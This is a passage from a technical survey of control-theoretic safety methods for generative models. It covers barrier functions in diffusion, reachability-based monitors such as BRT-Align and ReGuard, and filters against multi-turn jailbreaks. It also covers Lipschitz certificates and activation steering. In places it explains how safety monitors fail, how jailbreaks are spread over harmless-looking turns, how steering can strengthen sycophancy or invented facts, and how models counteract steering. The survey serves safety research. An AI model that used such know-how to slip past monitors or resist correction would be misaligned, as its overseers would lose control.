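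In another test, switching the controller off for the last 5% of denoising made no visible difference. When the controller was off for the last 30%, the image lost the thin bars across the window, and at 60% the image also lost the view through the glass. Early corrections therefore set the coarse layout, but the details need control until near the end. This test used a single random seed.

In a robot task that required pushing a T-shaped block to a target, the constraint limited how jerky the planned movement could be. Over 100 episodes, violations fell from an average of 14 per episode to 0, and the average reward stayed at 0.92. Generating a plan took 63 milliseconds instead of 47.

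### SafeDiffuser and constrained diffusers

SafeDiffuser can trap parts of a path. Once a point is safely on one side of an obstacle, the barrier may stop it from crossing to the side where the rest of the path runs. The second variant therefore lets the path violate the barrier condition early on, with a penalty, and the third variant's looser early constraint has a similar effect. In the maze tests, all three variants satisfied the constraints up to rounding error, but the task score fell from 1.02 to between 0.76 and 0.81, with wide variation between runs.

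Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, use three methods from constrained optimization. The first projects the path onto the set that satisfies the constraint after every denoising step. The primal-dual method adds a penalty to the denoising direction and raises its weight while the path violates the constraint. The augmented Lagrangian method also adds a quadratic penalty. For the primal-dual method, they prove convergence to a local optimum as the number of denoising steps goes to infinity. The basic constraint limits only an average, like the usual safety budget for text, but they also suggest a version that counts only violations.

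| Method | Total violation, small maze | Total violation, large maze | Seconds per step, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 7.316 | 12.400 | 0.002 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.222 |
| Projection | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Primal-dual | 0.013 | 0.069 | 0.003 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.003 |

Projection was as safe as SafeDiffuser here and 27 times faster. But on a simulated hopping robot, both took 0.93 seconds per step, so the speed advantage depends on the constraint.

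Zhang and colleagues also apply a barrier along the planned movement, so that each planned state keeps at least a fixed share of the previous state's safety score. This barrier applies over the robot's time, while SafeDiffuser's applies over denoising time. Neither covers the robot's execution of the plan. On the hopping robot, projection reduced planned violations to zero, but the executed movement still had a total violation of 0.29, compared with 2.61 without constraints. A separate network converts planned states into actions, and the certificate doesn't cover its errors. When Morales and colleagues ran 20 of their river plans on real robots, the robots stayed within 5 cm of the planned positions.

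In *AegisFlow*, Liu, Zhang and You (2026) argue that smallest-correction controllers leave paths close to the boundary because they react only to the immediate constraint. Their optimal control problem includes a penalty that becomes infinite at the boundary, so the controller keeps its distance in advance. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) instead generates a complete path and then corrects it. Liu and colleagues compared these methods in a maze with two obstacles. Clearance in the table is the lowest value of the obstacle formula minus 1, so a negative number means a collision.

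| Method | Clearance, first obstacle | Clearance, second obstacle | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained diffusion | −0.825 | −0.784 | 87 |
| SafeDiffuser, fixed barrier | 0.010 | 0.010 | 423 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 0.010 | 0.010 | 398 |
| SafeDiffuser, tightening | −0.003 | −0.003 | 125 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.020 | 0.041 | 66 |
| AegisFlow | 0.049 | 0.071 | 50 |

The first two SafeDiffuser variants avoided the obstacles, but their paths were very jerky. The tightening variant was smoother but crossed the boundary slightly, even though its theorem guarantees a safe final path. AegisFlow did best on every measure in the table, but its safety proof covers only the exact optimal control, not the approximation the software computes. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a smallest-correction filter as a backup.

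### Exact constraints and learned ones

The constraint on the window patch is exact, so a nonnegative final score guarantees that the image itself satisfies it, which anyone can check by comparing pixels. This guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the bedroom.

Gadginmath and colleagues had less success with the same constraint in Stable Diffusion, which denoises a compressed vector z and then decodes it into an image D(z). The patch came out blurred and in the wrong colors. They attribute this to the decoder not being invertible, but that can't be the whole explanation, because any z with h(D(z)) ≥ 0 decodes to an image that meets the constraint, whether or not D is invertible. Either no z decodes to the patch accurately enough, or the linearized corrections didn't reach one.

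No formula can check whether an image is harmful, so *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses learned safety functions such as NudeNet, a nudity detector, and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. These functions work on clean images, but a barrier has to score noisy ones during denoising. A barrier could score the predicted clean image instead, but as with text, the certificate would cover only the safety function's score.

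Gadginmath and colleagues tried CLIP scores and neural classifiers as barriers and report that several attempts failed. The classifiers sometimes rated unsafe images as safe with high confidence, so the barrier condition already held and the filter did nothing. When such a filter does act, it follows the classifier's gradient, which attackers also use to find small changes to an image that fool a classifier. A correction can therefore raise the safety score without removing the harmful content.

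## Backward reachability: detecting trajectories that will become unsafe

A text can score well on a classifier and still have no acceptable continuation. Similarly, in the earlier example x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), some states are within the limits, but no permitted inputs can keep the system there. Backward reachability finds such states by starting from the unsafe ones and working back to the states that lead to them.

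### Working back from failure

In the example, x must stay between −5 and 5 and u between −1 and 1, so the best input for a positive x is −1. Even with that input, states above 3 lead to states above 5, which break the limit. States above 2 lead to states above 3, states above 1.5 lead to states above 2, and the boundary keeps moving down towards 1. Every state above 1 or below −1 eventually breaks the limit, and these states form the backward reachable set.

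*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen et al., 2017) gives an example from air traffic. Two aircraft are unsafe if they are within five miles of each other, and the backward reachable set contains the states that could lead to a collision despite the best possible control. A backward reachable *set* contains states that lead to an unsafe state exactly at the end of a time horizon, while a *tube* contains those that lead to one at any time within it. A reply that turns abusive halfway and ends politely belongs in the tube but not in the set.

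For text, the search runs over a tree of continuations. Suppose a reply needs two more words. The first can be A, B or C, and either of two words can follow each. A negative safety score means the text is unsafe.

| First word | Score now | Ending the model would choose | Other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.2 |

At the start the score is 0.9, and the model, left alone, would write B. None of the partial texts looks unsafe, and B looks safest. Working back from the four unsafe endings gives three different sets:

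- **Harm without intervention:** B and C, where the model would choose an unsafe ending, and the start, where it would choose B.
- **Possible harm:** the start, A, B and C, since a bad choice can lead to harm from each.
- **Unavoidable harm:** only C.

A monitor that alerts a human reviewer has to predict whether harm will occur if nothing intervenes. A controller also needs the set of states from which harm is unavoidable, because it has to act before the model enters that set. At B, the controller can still switch to the other ending, but it has to avoid C before the model writes it. The possibility of harm is a poor trigger for an alarm on a single reply, because harm can follow almost any text. It matters more when an opponent makes the choices.

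*Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) calls a backward reachable set maximal if it consists of the states from which some control leads to the target, and minimal if it consists of the states from which every control does.

### The safety recursion

Let h(x) be the safety score. The safety value function V(x) is the lowest score on the rest of the path if the controller does its best:

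V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of V(next state) }.

Harm is unavoidable where V is negative. Replacing the maximum with the model's own choice gives harm without intervention, and replacing it with a minimum gives possible harm. In the tree:

| State | Score now | V, model's own choice | V, worst choice | V, best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
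| B | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.2 |

Reward value functions for decoding predict a final reward, while V measures the worst moment in a trajectory, so a good ending can't make up for earlier harm. If V assumes the best choice of input at each step, V(x) is never larger than the best V(next state), so some permitted input always keeps V from falling. A barrier function needs this property, which an ordinary classifier lacks.

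When there are disturbances, the controller maximizes the value function and the disturbance minimizes it. Bansal and colleagues let the disturbance respond to the controller's current input, so the guarantee covers the worst case. In a conversation, the user's next message can act as this disturbance.

Exact computation is possible only for small systems. A grid with 100 points per dimension has a million points in three dimensions and a trillion in six, while activations have thousands of dimensions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the usual substitute in robotics, which is to learn h from labeled observations and then learn V by reinforcement learning inside a world model. Because the exact recursion doesn't suit standard learning algorithms, researchers use a discounted one:

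V(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ min{ h(x), max over u of V(next state) },

with γ slightly below 1.

### BRT-Align

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) apply backward reachability to language models. Their method, BRT-Align, takes the newest token's activation at layer 20 as the state and assumes greedy decoding. This activation doesn't fully determine what comes next, because the model also uses attention keys and values cached from earlier tokens. Karnik and Bansal accept this loss of information to keep the state a fixed size.

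A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates the probability of offensive language, and the safety score is 0.5 minus that probability. A small network learns V from the model's own replies to prompts in BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harm. One version uses the discounted recursion with γ = 0.99. A simpler version trains V at every token to predict the finished reply's score.

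During generation, the controller does nothing while V is above a threshold between 0 and 0.3. At or below the threshold, it draws random vectors of length up to R and adds the one that gives the highest V.

### Does V keep its worst-case meaning?

Karnik and Bansal define the backward reachable tube as the set of states from which harm follows under *every* control. They acknowledge, however, that the function they train includes no control and predicts what happens if greedy decoding continues undisturbed. An alarm therefore signals harm if nothing intervenes, but doesn't show that the harm is unavoidable.

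That is the right question for a monitor and a reasonable trigger for steering, since no correction could help if harm were unavoidable. But "worst-case" now refers only to the worst moment on one path, not to unlucky token draws or a hostile user. A negative V also doesn't show whether a successful correction exists.

The discount also limits how far ahead the recursive version can detect unsafe text. Suppose the text scores 0.5, the best possible score, until it turns offensive n tokens later and scores −0.5. The discounted value is then 0.5 − 0.99^n, which is negative only if n is at most 68. If the offensive text scores −0.1, the limit is 18 tokens. A threshold above zero extends this range but produces more false alarms.

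One problem with the correction is that V was trained on unedited activations, but the controller uses it to rank edited ones, as in RE-CONTROL. Karnik and Bansal call the edits minimal, yet they chose R = 100 for Qwen2-1.5B, whose largest layer-20 activation has a length of 80. Random vectors in such a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so most of each edit probably has little to do with safety.

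### How well and how early it detects offensive text

The tests used five models and three datasets: BeaverTails, RealToxicityPrompts and UltraSafety. The baselines were RE-CONTROL and SaP, the polytope method. The monitors performed as follows on Llama2-7B.

| Monitor | Unsafe replies flagged | Safe replies left alone |
|---|---|---|
| SaP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-CONTROL | 0% | 100% |
| BRT-Align, recursion | 98.5% | 75.0% |
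| BRT-Align, final labels | 96.0% | 84.0% |

BRT-Align clearly worked best, but reachability may not be the reason. RE-CONTROL also learns to predict the finished reply's safety, like the version with final labels, so the difference between 0% and 96% probably comes from the training details. The comparison also omits the most natural baseline, running the offensive-language classifier on the text as it is generated.

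The recursive version first flagged unsafe replies after 7 to 12 tokens on average, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29 for final labels. Karnik and Bansal say it warns 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful text, but the position of the first flag doesn't measure that lead because it doesn't show when the offensive words appear. A monitor that flagged every reply at its first token would have the earliest possible first flags, so part of the recursive version's earlier warning may reflect its higher rate of false alarms.

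For steering, the first four columns of results below cover only prompts that led to unsafe replies without steering, and the last two cover all prompts. Every figure is the percentage of replies that were safe.

| Model | SaP | RE-CONTROL | BRT-Align, final labels | BRT-Align, recursion | All prompts, unsteered | All prompts, recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7 | 33.4 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 96.8 |
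| Llama2-7B | 19.0 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 73.1 | 90.1 | 95.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6 | 38.0 | 66.5 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 96.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9 | 16.9 | 28.6 | 54.0 | 96.1 | 97.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3 | 40.4 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. On gpt-oss-20b, repairing 67% of the unsafe replies should raise overall safety from 98.1% to about 99.4%, but overall safety reached only 98.3%. Uneven results across the datasets can explain only part of the gap. Either steering made some safe replies unsafe, or the replies varied between runs for other reasons.

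BRT-Align was faster than both baselines, but its replies were less related to the prompt. On Qwen2, the similarity between prompt and reply was 0.47, compared with 0.56 for the baselines. One steered reply includes a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The same classifier defined offensive text and scored the results, so this reply would count as a success.

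### Recovering instead of refusing

Because an agent often can't make a situation safe by stopping, *From Refusal to Recovery* trains a guardrail, ReGuard, that predicts failure and supplies a replacement action. Unlike BRT-Align, ReGuard keeps the maximum over actions in the recursion, so a negative value is meant to indicate that failure is unavoidable.

ReGuard is a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters that reads a text description of the situation. The safety score comes from the simulator, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. During training, ReGuard tries actions in the simulator and adjusts its token scores until each predicts the lowest safety score that will follow if the agent picks that token and then acts as safely as it can. The token with the highest score is the recovery action. To avoid gibberish, ReGuard considers only tokens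 that make up the top 90% of the original model's probability.

In the driving test, a car moves at constant speed past two obstacles, and the agent chooses left, straight or right. The recursion also includes a goal the car must reach. Each policy in this table controlled the car from start to finish.

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simulator's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
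| Trained on that policy's judgments of single actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgments of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, no training for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Training on single actions worked almost as well as training with the exact state when the labels took later consequences into account. A language model's predictions of those consequences were much less useful.

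In the next test, other models drove and the guardrails only intervened. The comparison monitor, built like the safety classifier LlamaGuard, predicted only whether the next action would cause a failure, and stopped the car if so. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation. Its success rate was no higher than without a guardrail. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, because the monitor's warnings came too late.

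According to the text given to the agent, the car travels 5 meters per decision and has a turning radius of 12 meters. If the car heads straight for the edge of the road, it therefore needs 12 meters to turn parallel to the edge. A monitor that checks only the next move doesn't flag the danger until the car is 5 meters from the edge, when a crash is already unavoidable.

ReGuard's forecasts were still too optimistic. Among actions after which its own recovery policy would fail, the monitor caught only 56%.

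In a shopping test, the agent had five chances to remove items and bring a cart under $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. ReGuard's base model succeeded with five without the training, so the test is only weak evidence that the training helped.

In the third setting, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, played by another Llama model. ReGuard was given the correct steering action, so this mainly tested its ability to persuade. When it gave advice only if it expected danger, safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who responded only to urgent warnings, they rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard intervened at most steps in both cases (62% and 72%, respectively).

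The paper gives no formal safety guarantee for the learned guardrail. The guardrail also needs a simulator with reliable safety signals, which many agent tasks lack.

### Barriers across the turns of a conversation

A user can spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks harmless. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) therefore treats each exchange as a time step. One network updates a state of 768 numbers after every user message. A second network uses that state and the next message to predict how harmful the reply would be.

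Hu and colleagues define their barrier as the highest harm score that any plausible next message could produce. Under their theorem, the conversation stays safe if, at every turn, no plausible message is harmful at that turn or the next. This condition is close to assuming the conclusion. Nobody can search all plausible messages, so for training they assume that messages from recorded attacks are the worst ones. In use, the filter scores only the message that arrives and blocks it if the score is too high. The filter is therefore a message classifier with memory, and its protection depends on its accuracy.

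On GPT-4o, the filter reduced the success rates of three types of attack from 60.0% to 3.5%, from 56.5% to 26.0%, and from 72.5% to 32.5%. One training term requires the conversation to stay safe after each of the early turns. Removing it raised the success rate of one type of attack on GPT-3.5, at a looser threshold, from 13.5% to 38.5%, so training on how the conversation develops helped.

However, raising the safety margin from 0 to only 0.001 lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score from 64.5 to 46.7. Scores near the boundary seem to be very close together. In one published conversation, an acceptable question scored −0.0009 and the harmful request scored 0.0002.

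*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter on seven types of attack against Llama 3.1 8B. The filter reduced the average attack success rate from 74.9% to 50.6%, but the effect varied widely. The rate fell from 86.7% to 7.5% for one type and only from 90.8% to 85.8% for another. The filter also reduced full compliance with harmless requests from 93.0% to 87.5%. The paper's own method, which trains the model to reason about the whole conversation before replying, reduced attack success to 14.5% without lowering compliance.

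Their results also suggest a limit to early warning. The trained model detected signs of manipulation in only 4% of attack conversations at the first turn, but in 85% by the seventh. An attack that opens with an ordinary question may give the monitor nothing to detect. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest turn at which the proposed reply would give the user enough to cause harm. Its monitor aims to intervene just before that reply is sent, which leaves harmless exploratory conversations alone.

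### What early warning gains and what false alarms cost

If a system holds back each reply until it is finished, a classifier can check the whole text, so predicting unsafe output early mainly saves computation. Early prediction matters more when users see tokens immediately or an agent's actions have lasting effects.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones when unsafe replies are rare. Llama2-7B gave unsafe replies to 14% of the BeaverTails prompts and 4% of the UltraSafety prompts. If BRT-Align's recursive monitor flags 98.5% of unsafe replies and 25% of safe ones, only 39% of its alarms would be correct on BeaverTails and 14% on UltraSafety. Tests with equal numbers of safe and unsafe replies don't reveal this problem.

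Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, prove a bound on false alarms. Their V is the probability that the base model's reply will end safely, and their filter allows only tokens for which V is at least c. Among replies for which V ever falls below c, fewer than a share c end safely. If a share p of all replies is safe, the share of safe replies that trigger the filter is therefore at most

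[c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p)/p].

With p = 86%, this is 16% for c = 0.5 and 4% for c = 0.2.

With exact values, lowering the threshold c doesn't let any unsafe reply through. It only delays the intervention, because V reaches zero by the end of every unsafe reply. If the prompt's value is at least c, there is also always an allowed token, because V at each step is the average of its possible values at the next step. This prevents the empty candidate sets that could occur with the earlier token filters.

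A learned V can violate the bound. Einbinder and colleagues address this by using a separate set of safe replies to choose c, which limits false alarms to a chosen rate for similar prompts. The calibration uses no unsafe replies, so it does not limit how often the filter misses harm.

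## How far the guarantees hold under model error, unfamiliar inputs and adversaries

Robust control deals with wrong models and unpredictable disturbances. Its guarantees need two numbers in advance: the largest possible disturbance and the largest possible error in the model. Suppose the true system is

x(k+1) = (0.9 + d) x(k) + u(k) + w(k),

where the size of the unknown model error d is at most D and that of the disturbance w is at most W. With the feedback u = −0.4x, each step multiplies the state by at most 0.5 + D, so its long-run size is at most W/(0.5 − D). That is 2.5W for D = 0.1 and 10W for D = 0.4, and from D = 0.5 on there is no bound. A developer who has no value for D has no guarantee either, however small the true error is.

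The values these guarantees depend on are rarely known for generative models. Calculating the barrier margin requires the classifier's largest error over all states, and calculating the tracking bound for activations requires each layer's true curvature, but researchers have only estimated such quantities from samples.

Barrier proofs that treat depth as continuous introduce another model error, the gap between a smooth path and a finite stack of layers. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues give conditions under which a network whose layers add updates to their input stays within any chosen distance of its continuous version. The weights must be bounded, the activation function smooth and the inputs limited to a bounded set, and the designer must be free to add layers and shrink each update. For example, approximating ẋ = x from x = 1 with 12 equal steps gives 2.61 at time 1, and 100 steps give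 2.70, while the exact value is 2.72. A trained model has a fixed number of layers with fixed updates, so this result doesn't provide an error bound D for it.

### What counts as a small change to a text

The disturbances engineers usually consider, such as gusts of wind, can be arbitrarily weak, but the smallest change to a text is one token. Replacing a token moves the network's input by the distance between the old token's vector and the new one's. If that distance is at least 1 for every pair of tokens, a guarantee for replacements that move the input by less than 0.5 covers only the original text.

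The standard measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how it leads to a certificate. If a classifier's top score exceeds the second by M, no change to the input shorter than

M / (√2 L)

can alter the decision. With M = 3, this radius is 2.1 for L = 1 and 0.002 for L = 1,000.

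For text, Brau and colleagues describe a certificate whose radius is measured in token edits instead of distance. A radius of two edits would cover every text that differs from the original by at most two inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. Such a certificate suits typing errors and word swaps, but an attacker can write an entirely different prompt outside the radius, including one that random testing would almost never find.

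A certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a toxicity classifier wrongly passes a reply, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will also pass close variants of that reply.

### Lipschitz bounds for attention

Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, because its scores multiply one token's vector by another's. Suppose each token is a single number, and a token with value q attends to two others with values R and −R. The scores are qR and −qR, so the output, a weighted average of R and −R, is R·tanh(qR). Near q = 0, the output changes R² times as fast as q. With R = 10, moving q from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to 7.6. With R = 100, moving q from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to 76.

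*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews bounds that apply within a limited region and grow with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens. Layer normalization limits the size of the vectors passed to attention, so a finite bound usually exists in practice, but it can be very large.

The bounds also multiply from layer to layer. If each of Gemma2-2B's 26 layers could at most double a change, the bound for the whole network would be 2²⁶, or about 67 million. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* by limiting the weights throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

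We can infer almost nothing about the model's behavior from that number. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation entry was 160 in the model with the enormous bound and 148,480 in the ordinary model. Multiplying the layer bounds assumes that every layer amplifies a change as much as it can and outputs it in the direction that the next layer amplifies most.

A bound can be tighter if it depends on where attention actually goes. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove that the sensitivity of softmax is at most

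p₁ (1 − p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest attention weights. Two equal weights of 0.5 give 0.5, while weights of 0.98 and 0.01 give only 0.03. The resulting bound for a whole attention layer was tighter than earlier ones throughout a large vision transformer.

Yudin and colleagues then trained a smaller vision transformer to keep this sensitivity low. Accuracy on images altered by one kind of attack rose from 13.1% to 18.9%. Under a stronger attack it rose from 2.1% to 3.6%, so the model still misclassified almost every image. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%.

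Current Lipschitz bounds are not tight enough to certify a steered language model. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image models.

A guarantee can fail in software even when the theorem behind it is correct. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified a digit classifier as robust on 98.42% of test images, although attacks succeeded within the certified distance. More generally, the usual algorithm for computing the most a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early makes the Lipschitz constant L too small and the certified radius too large.

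### Certifying one attention head

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies how far a single attention head's output can move in a chosen direction. Computing this exactly is NP-hard, even for two tokens, if the attending token and the tokens it reads can each vary within a box. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem efficiently.

The problem becomes easy if each token comes from a list of allowed substitutes. Fifty tokens with ten substitutes each allow about 10⁵² combinations, but we can find the worst one efficiently. For word swaps, this directly helps only at the first layer. In deeper layers, the vectors that a head reads already mix information from several tokens, so a list of substitutes for each word no longer gives a separate list for each vector.

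For continuous changes, Ataei replaces the exact problem with an easier one whose answer is never below the exact one. The table compares this certificate with CROWN, a standard method that bounds one operation at a time, on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. The gap is how far each method's bound exceeds the largest output found, as a share of the output's range.

| Size of the change, relative to the token's vector | Median gap, Ataei | Median gap, CROWN |
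|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.2% | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 64% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 217% |

The certificate guarantees high accuracy only for changes up to about 0.4% of the length of a token's activation vector. Steering edits can be far larger, and Karnik and Bansal's could even be longer than the activation itself.

CROWN's bounds are looser because it combines the worst cases of separate operations, which can't all happen together. On the unit circle, x² + y² is always 1, but bounding x² and y² separately gives an upper bound of 2. For the variance inside GPT-2's layer normalization, bounding terms separately overestimates the quadratic part of the change by a factor of 767. Ataei leaves open how to certify guarantees through several layers, which a language model would require.

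### Which traits a steering vector controls

A guarantee also depends on the actuator, the part of a system that carries out the controller's commands, such as a car's brakes. In activation steering, the actuator is the added vector. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested steering vectors for 50 behaviors. They computed each vector from 200 examples, added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and varied its strength from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100.

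| Kind of behavior | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked about as well as prompting for general dispositions but much worse for roles that need particular knowledge. Some undesirable traits, including a tendency to invent facts, were among the easiest to strengthen, so access to a model's activations is a security concern. The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table, because character types and formatting styles reached the highest peaks in a separate test that varied the steering strength, and personality traits peaked lower.

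As steering strength increased, trait scores first rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Averaged over all trials, relevance was 44.0 with steering and 78.6 to 82.4 with prompting. A simple feedback controller fails with an actuator like this because, past the peak, it responds to a trait score below its target by increasing the strength, which lowers the score further.

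Bas and Novak found no relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and the trait scores that steering achieved (a correlation of −0.045). In their experiment, this distance would not have helped a developer predict which vectors would work before using them. They tested only one layer of one model, so some of the behaviors that responded poorly might respond better at another layer or in another model.

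Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions and found, by contrast, that steering was more reliable where the two groups of activations separated well along the steering direction. The difference may come from how each study measured separation. A measure that accounts for the spread within each group can predict success even when the distance between the groups' averages does not. For example, two groups whose averages are 2 apart overlap heavily if each has a standard deviation of 4, but groups whose averages are 1 apart hardly overlap if each has a standard deviation of 0.2.

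### When steering pushes the wrong way

Braun also found that steering moved between 3% and 50% of the samples in each dataset away from the intended behavior. For a feedback controller, a reversed effect is worse than a weak one. In the system x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + b·u(k), let x be the error, u(k) = −0.4x(k) the correction, and b the unknown strength of the actuator. The error dies out for any b between −0.25 and 4.75. At b = −1, the correction acts in the wrong direction and each step multiplies the error by 1.3.

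Measuring a probe's score during generation doesn't solve this problem, because the text may not match the score, as LiSeCo's tests on unfamiliar kinds of text showed.

### Effects on other behavior

Steering one behavior also changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviors in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, strengthening one behavior could increase a second, while strengthening the second reduced the first. The similarity between the two behaviors' steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects.

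This is evidence against the simplest picture, in which every trait is a direction and later layers leave the added vector unchanged. If that were true, the effect of A on B would be the dot product of the two directions (for vectors of equal length). A would then affect B as much as B affects A, and making the directions perpendicular would remove the side effects. However, the study found that a forecasting method could rank the side effects and predict their sign before any steering.

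*SteeringSafety* (2025) reports how steering for one kind of safety affects other kinds. Social behavior and moral judgment changed most, by more than 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% on the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2%. Some effects were hard to anticipate. For example, reducing one kind of bias could increase another, and steering against hallucination shifted political views in opposite directions in different models.

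Prompting may also work as well as activation steering while using fewer resources. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), no activation method beat a steering prompt on either of two models when the comparison counted both the intended effect and the side effects. Among the activation methods, those with learned interventions tended to do better. Prompting isn't a substitute where the controller must resist a hostile user, since the user can write prompts too.

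### Models that recover from steering

A language model can also counteract the steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday tasks while steering them towards unrelated topics. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. It restarted in 7.4% of replies and improved its answer in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved their answers in fewer than 1% of replies. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

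When a steered model corrects itself, it seems to be reacting mostly to the text already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time. But the steered model stayed on topic better after a natural correction than after a matched on-topic opening, so the text doesn't fully explain the behavior. Adding an instruction to get back on track raised the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%.

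These figures count only corrections stated in the output, so silent ones may be more common. The steering was also deliberately made strong enough to spoil the first answer. Useful steering would normally be gentler and stay on topic, so it might not trigger the same corrections. If it does, the model will counteract a safety controller just as it counteracts an attacker, because it has no way to distinguish the two.

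### Why small interventions may be worthwhile

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to steer gently. In its theory, the benefit at first grows in proportion to the steering strength r, while the damage to unrelated abilities grows only with r².

The benefit is linear because the steering vector raises the scores of aligned answers relative to misaligned ones by an amount proportional to the steering strength r. If each unit of strength raises them by at least 2m, softmax multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^(2mr). With m = 1 and r = 1, odds of 1 to 3 become at least about 2.5 to 1, and the share of aligned answers rises from 25% to at least 71%.

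The damage is quadratic because, on unrelated questions, the vector acts like random noise on the scores. Suppose two wrong answers are equally likely, and noise raises one score by 0.4 and lowers the other by 0.4. Their weights are multiplied by 1.49 and 0.67, which average 1.08. The first-order effects cancel, so the combined weight of the wrong answers rises by only 8%. Doubling the noise makes the increase 34%, about four times as much.

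The theorem's upper limit on the chance of a correct answer is, in its tightest form,

P / [P + (1 − P)(1 + c²r²/2)],

where P is the chance without steering and c measures the noise. With P = 90%, c = 0.4 and m = 1, the two results give:

| Strength r | Aligned answers, at least | Correct answers to other questions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 90% |
| 1 | 71% | 89% |
| 2 | 95% | 87% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 75% |
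| 10 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

The last column gives only an upper bound. At r = 1, the theorem is consistent with an accuracy of either 89% or 40%, so it doesn't prove that gentle steering reduces accuracy only slightly. The evidence for that comes from experiments on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, where a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the typical behavior in all four tests, while accuracy on general knowledge questions fell modestly, roughly along a parabola.

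The theory makes two main assumptions. The first is that the change in the last layer separates aligned from misaligned answers to the question being asked. For longer answers, this must hold at every token. Braun's reversed samples appear to violate this assumption. The second is that the noise is random with respect to the most likely answers to unrelated questions. The systematic side effects in the study of 67 behaviors cast doubt on this, because a consistent push against correct answers would do damage in proportion to r, not r².

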